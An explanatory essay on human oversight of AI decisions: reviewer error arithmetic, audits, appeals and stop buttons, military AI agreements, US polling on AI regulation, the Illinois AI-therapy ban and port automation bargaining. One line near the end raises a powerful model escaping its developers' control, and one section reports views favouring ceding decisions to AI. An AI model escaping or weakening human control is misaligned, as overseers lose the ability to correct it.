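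Beck and colleagues' results support Green's doubts about reviewers, at least for tasks that require knowledge the reviewers lack. It is harder to show that the promise of oversight leads agencies to adopt worse algorithms, because nobody knows what the agencies would have done without that promise. Requiring evidence in advance seems sensible either way. An agency could test its reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their work, as airport security services do with images of fake weapons.

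### A reviewer who adds errors

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, corrects 30 percent of the errors and overturns 1 percent of the correct decisions. The reviewer removes 6 errors (0.30 × 20) and adds about 10 (0.01 × 980), so the total rises from 20 to about 24.

In general, review reduces the number of errors when:

share of errors caught × AI's errors > share of correct decisions overturned × AI's correct decisions

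The table shows what the same reviewer would do to AIs with different error rates.

| AI's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| 32 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

A reviewer who was useful when an organization first bought its AI can therefore become harmful as the AI improves, even if the reviewer's performance stays the same. That performance might also decline, since it is hard to stay alert for an error that appears once in 200 cases. For review to break even with 20 errors, the reviewer would have to catch 49 percent of them or overturn fewer than 0.6 percent of the correct decisions.

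Some errors are often more harmful than others, but an error count weights them all equally. In the example with 20 errors, review would still be worthwhile if each error the reviewer removed did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as each one they added. An insurer could make this more likely by letting reviewers overturn only refusals, because a wrongful approval does less harm than a wrongful refusal.

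### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, connects Article 22 with human dignity and explains that it protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". Someone who loses a housing benefit may want to explain that they missed an appointment because they were in the hospital. They may also want a reason for the decision and the name of an official responsible for it. These things can matter even if the official reaches the same result as the AI.

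This is a good reason to involve people, but it doesn't support every kind of review. The insurer's doctor never speaks to the patients, gives them no reasons and has no time to consider anything unusual about them. The doctor's approval therefore does little for their dignity and may reduce accuracy. A conversation with an official who can reverse the decision would do much more, even if it happened only on request.

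A person can be responsible for an AI system without approving every case. A hospital can make a named manager responsible for its scheduling AI, including the decision to keep using it. That may be fairer than blaming a clerk who had a few seconds to spot an error. But the manager's responsibility means little unless patients can complain to the manager and the hospital has to compensate them for harm.

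A conflict remains when a person wants a human to decide but the human would make more mistakes. If human review adds four errors per 1,000 decisions, four more people receive a wrong decision so that all 1,000 can have a human one. Whether that is worth it depends on how the errors affect those people. The review would be hard to justify if the errors were missed cancers, but easier if they were mistaken parking fines that the city could refund.

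### Alternatives to approving every decision

An organization can have people review only selected cases. Reviewing 1,000 decisions at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. In the same time, staff could spend 20 minutes on each of 100 doubtful cases. Suppose those 100 cases contain 12 of the AI's 20 errors, and the extra time lets reviewers catch 60 percent of those errors while still overturning 1 percent of correct decisions. They would remove about 7 errors and add about 1, leaving 14 instead of the 24 that remain after reviewing everything.

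This depends on knowing which cases are doubtful. If the selection were no better than chance, the 100 cases would contain only 2 errors, and review would remove 1.2 and add 1. If the AI is confident when it is wrong, its worst mistakes would also be among the 900 cases that nobody reads. Reviewers should therefore check some randomly chosen cases as well.

A right of appeal lets the people affected choose which decisions get reviewed. They often know facts that neither the AI nor a reviewer has, and they have a strong reason to point out a mistake. The GDPR's right to contest a decision already works this way. However, people can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and someone who is ill or doesn't speak the language may give up. Appeals also miss errors that help the applicant or that nobody notices, such as a scan that wrongly came back clear, which gives the patient no reason to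 complain.

Audits can find errors that never lead to an appeal. An auditor checks a sample of past decisions and estimates how often the AI is wrong. The sample has to be large if errors are rare. Audits can also reveal patterns that someone reading one case at a time would miss, such as an AI refusing applicants from one group more often than similar applicants from another group. But finding a pattern doesn't help the people already refused unless the organization reopens their cases.

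Being able to stop an AI is most useful when one fault causes many errors quickly. Suppose a bad update makes an AI get 200 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. If someone stops it after 100 decisions, it will have made about 20 errors instead of the 200 it would have made over 1,000. Experienced Claude Code users do something similar when they approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. A stop button works only if someone is watching and there is another way to get the work done, and it doesn't help with a rare mistake that looks like a normal decision.

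Audits and the power to halt the AI are probably enough for routine appointments, because staff can correct most mistakes later. When a patient could be refused medical treatment, a person should make the decision beforehand, because the patient may get worse while waiting for an appeal. The patient should still have a right of appeal, and the person deciding needs enough time and knowledge to make good decisions.

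### Military decisions

A military strike is an extreme case, because an appeal or an audit can't bring back the people it kills. Governments have begun to state the same expectation of human control that patients and drivers express. On November 20, 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At a White House summit in September, Xi had already called for AI to remain "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

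Bessent's two phrases set different standards. Requiring a person's involvement in any military decision would prevent a ship's defenses from shooting down an incoming missile on their own, while a rule covering only major actions would probably allow it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

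The word "involved" also sets a low standard. An officer who has one minute to approve a list of 50 targets is involved, but has about as much control as the insurer's doctor. To meet the expectations people seem to have of human control, the two governments would need to specify what evidence and how much time the officer must be given, and who is accountable for a wrongful strike. They would also need some way to check each other's compliance, because an outside observer can't tell whether a person approved a missile launch.

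## The politics of adoption

Voters seem to want human control of AI as much as presidents say they do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans consider it extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. But disliking AI in one task often has no political effect, since people who dislike AI recipes, for example, can ignore them. People who use AI every day may still want the government to slow it down.

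### Using AI and wanting it slowed

The same poll included interviews with 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent too slowly. The result was similar in February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent said too quickly, 2 percent said too slowly and 16 percent were unsure.

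CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. A pause may have been easier to support than a stop because it would end once safety was proven.

Many people who want limits on AI use it themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey of 1,505 adults from May 2026. In the survey, 65 percent had used a language model such as ChatGPT in the past week, yet 64 percent agreed that AI will replace people in most tasks and so "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life". At least 29 percent therefore did both (65 + 64 − 100).

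The wording may have raised the second figure. The other 36 percent chose the statement that AI will help us find greater purpose by "freeing human beings from most routine tasks". The first statement has AI replacing people in most tasks, while the second has it taking over only routine ones. Someone could believe that each change would have the stated effect, but the survey apparently offered no middle answer.

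The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 whether the government had regulated AI too little, too much or about right. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63 percent said too little, compared with 71 percent of those who had not used it at all. By a rough calculation, that gap could be due to chance. The two groups differed much more in what they expected from AI. Of the heavy users, 29 percent thought it would have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 54 percent of non-users.

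People can use AI and want it regulated without contradiction, just as they can drive and want speed limits. One teacher told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply worried about its effects on children and frustrated by the lack of regulation. She can control how she uses AI in her own work, but not what a company offers her students.

People also tend to worry more about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, voters were almost evenly divided on whether AI hurts or helps their own lives (30 to 26 percent), but far more thought it hurts than helps privacy (63 to 13) and job creation (56 to 21) (Balara, 2026). In the Elon survey, 42 percent of users said AI had improved their critical thinking and 8 percent said it had made it worse, but 55 percent of adults were not confident that other people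 would keep their ability to think critically. Some users may be right to worry about other people's critical thinking but overestimate how much AI has helped their own.

### What a general poll can't show

A poll about AI in general is weak evidence of what people think about a particular task. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how people felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", and 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited. Some may have been thinking of fake videos and others of losing their jobs, and their answers don't show whether they would let AI translate a letter.

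Annenberg asked about 13 areas separately, six in the summer and seven in the spring. The table shows five of them.

| Area | Expect AI to have a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% |
| Education and skill development | 29% | 40% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

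Even within a single area, people's views of AI depend on the task. Most people expect AI to help medical research, but according to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), most are uncomfortable with it making medical diagnoses. They are also uncomfortable with it doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxi, but are comfortable with using it to proofread and search online.

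A question's wording can also change how divided the country appears. Annenberg found that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated. Annenberg asked people to judge a government led by a Republican president, whose record Democrats may disapprove of on almost any issue, while Rutgers asked what the rules should be, whoever makes them.

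Differences by party and age also vary from poll to poll. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. Republicans may have changed their minds as President Trump spoke against a slowdown, or the two pollsters may reach different people. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that people aged 65 and over were the most likely to call the pace too fast, at 79 percent, but in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 and over. Neither poll alone is enough to conclude much about age.

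### How a dislike becomes a demand

People need a law mainly when they can't avoid a use of AI on their own. A homeowner who doesn't trust a cleaning robot can choose not to buy one, but a job applicant can't stop an employer from using AI to reject them. The applicant's only protection may be a rule that applies to every employer.

A political demand also needs a specific target. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and summer 2026. Heavy AI users opposed them almost as often as everyone else. A planned data center has an address and usually needs a permit, so opponents know whom to pressure and when. People who feel that AI is changing society too fast have no similar permit hearing where they can object.

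Voters who want limits on AI also don't know whom to trust to set them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities at every level of education doubted the government would do so. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly. Many voters therefore won't believe a candidate who promises regulation, so the candidate gains less from the promise than the popularity of regulation suggests.

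In politics, small groups with a lot to lose are often more effective than large groups with a little to lose. Suppose a limit on automation is worth $15,000 a year to each of 1,000 workers and costs each of 10 million customers $2 a year. The customers lose $20 million in total and the workers gain only $15 million, but few customers will campaign over $2 a year. The workers can win even if most of the public would prefer automation.

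### Forbidding AI therapy in Illinois

In August 2025, Illinois adopted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. The therapist may not let AI talk to clients as a therapist would, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt.

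These terms fit public opinion fairly well. Many Americans consider the job of therapist off limits to AI, and the law still allows AI to do the paperwork. The law also reflects an objection in principle, because it makes no exception for an AI that proves as good as a therapist. But state officials defended it mainly by citing the harm that unqualified chatbots could do, which is an objection about performance. If performance were the only concern, the state could instead license products that pass a clinical trial.

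Officials also said the law would protect the jobs of mental health workers. Moral and economic motives can support the same ban, and the economic motive doesn't make the concern for patients insincere.

The Illinois law changed what companies sell more than what people can do. The makers of Ash, an AI therapy app, stopped serving people in the state. General chatbots remained available because their makers don't market them as therapy, but many people talk to them about their problems. Someone in distress may therefore switch from an app designed for therapy to one that wasn't. That could make them less safe, unless the therapy app was no better and only appeared more trustworthy.

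### Bargaining over automation at the ports

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won limits on automation without persuading the public that automated cranes are wrong. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days. The employers agreed to raise wages by about 62 percent over six years, and the two sides postponed the dispute over automation. They settled it in January 2025, a week before the deadline for a second strike, and nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract in February.

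The contract forbids fully automated equipment, which runs without a human operator. Employers can introduce equipment that automates part of the work, but they must first agree with the union on how to staff it. The contract also ties new equipment to new union jobs. It runs until September 2030.

After actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023, film studios agreed to get their consent and pay them before using digital replicas of them. The agreement doesn't ban replicas, so actors can still license their faces if they want to.

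The dockworkers objected mainly to losing work, so employers could partly meet their objection with jobs and higher pay. But money won't change the mind of someone who thinks a machine should never counsel a suicidal person. Bargained limits are therefore easier to adjust as technology improves, and the two sides will have to negotiate again when the contract ends. The Illinois law has no end date, so it stays in force until the legislature changes it.

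However, bargaining gives influence only to people who can stop something valuable. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. A freelance translator may lose as much as a dockworker would, but can't shut down a port by refusing to work. Shoppers don't take part in the bargaining either, although they may pay more for goods if the ports are slower.

### Who pays for adoption and for refusal

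The costs of adopting AI may fall most heavily on people with low pay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports an analysis by the investment firm Apollo that compared wages in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. The analysis used records of how people used Anthropic's model Claude to measure each job's exposure to AI. After 2023, real wages in the most exposed jobs grew 6.7 percentage points less than in less exposed ones, while employment showed no clear change.

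| Occupations by wage | Estimated effect on wages in highly exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Lowest-paid quarter | −10.7% |
| Second quarter | −5.4% |
| Third quarter | −4.0% |
| Highest-paid quarter | No significant effect |

Apollo puts the total wage loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Anthropic's head of economics, however, found no visible damage to the American labor market, and a review of the research found little sign of falling wages across the economy. These findings can all be true because the exposed workers are only about 3.7 percent of the labor force, so a 6.7-point slowdown in their wages would lower the national average by about a quarter of a point. Apollo's result depends on one company's usage data and covers fewer than half of all occupations. Something other than AI may also have slowed wages in the exposed jobs after 2023.

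Worry about losing work to AI varies with income and age. Tech Newsday reports that 56 percent of people with household incomes under $50,000 worried about AI displacing jobs, compared with 47 percent of those with higher incomes. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44 percent of people aged 30 to 49 worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, but only 8 percent of those aged 65 and over did, mostly because few of them still work. Retired voters would risk little of their own income by supporting rapid automation, but many don't support it.

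Some workers resist AI at work. In a survey by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, and 30 percent of those gave fear of losing their job as the main reason. But the survey counted entering company information into unapproved AI tools as sabotage, so the 29 percent may include some employees who broke the rules because they like using AI.

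The harm from refusing AI often falls on people who have no human expert to turn to. A person in Illinois with good insurance can see a therapist even if AI therapy is banned. A person without insurance may have to choose between a chatbot and nothing, and banning the chatbot doesn't make a therapist any easier to get. Whether the ban harms that person depends on whether the chatbot would help, but a wealthy person who supports the ban risks much less by being wrong. In the Elon survey, 49 percent of users said a language model had played a role in managing a medical condition, so restricting medical advice from AI would affect many people.

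Yam and colleagues found that lower-income Americans were less open than richer ones to AI handling prescription refills. They may expect hospitals and insurers to use AI to replace the staff they see now rather than to add services they lack. A rule could distinguish between these two uses by letting clinics offer an AI therapist to people on a waiting list, while barring insurers from refusing to pay for a human therapist because the AI exists.

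### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

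According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

All three leaders say that people should remain in charge of society. The remaining dispute is over what Amodei's earlier remarks meant and how widely Anthropic's staff share the view Axios described.

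Amodei's distinction works well for a self-driving car. The passenger chooses the destination, the trip ends, and a city can withdraw the company's permit. It works less well for decisions about people. An AI that decides one prisoner's parole is completing a task, but one that decides every parole case in a state also sets the standard for who goes free. That is much closer to governing, even if each case looks like a separate task.

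The public objects to more uses of AI than the company leaders do. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten people would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. For each of these decisions, 45 to 54 percent didn't want AI involved at all. Many people also reject AI for tasks that Amodei would allow, such as driving a taxi. A company can promise never to let AI govern and still sell products that most people don't want making decisions about them.

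### Task rules and general limits

Rules for particular tasks fit the differences in public opinion better than one rule for all AI. Depending on how strict it was, a single law would either ban proofreading tools that most people like or let AI decide parole. Banning AI from a list of jobs is a clumsy way to write task-specific rules, however, because one job contains many tasks and a general chatbot can do a therapist's work without being called a therapist.

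Lawmakers could write rules for kinds of decisions, such as those that could lead to someone losing a job, a home or their freedom. Disclosure is the easiest place to start. In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent of respondents wanted employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants, and 77 percent wanted schools to do so when evaluating students. Fewer than 6 percent disagreed with either. But disclosure alone wouldn't satisfy people who want a human to decide.

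Rules about individual tasks can't address every concern. Some harms come from many acceptable uses together. An office worker may be glad to give AI the scheduling, then the invoices, then the reports, and lose the job once no tasks are left. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on the number of jobs", and 65 percent expected a decrease. Task rules also can't keep a powerful model from escaping its developers' control before anyone has given it a task.

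Public opinion therefore supports rules about decisions to govern how organizations use AI, and general limits on how fast companies develop it. Support for general limits is broad but vague. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may want a safety test before each release, a tax on automation or a halt to data centers, and may not be willing to give up anything for it. Pollsters could test this by asking whether people would still want a two-year slowdown if it delayed new medicines by two years, or if they had to keep using today's chatbot until it ended.
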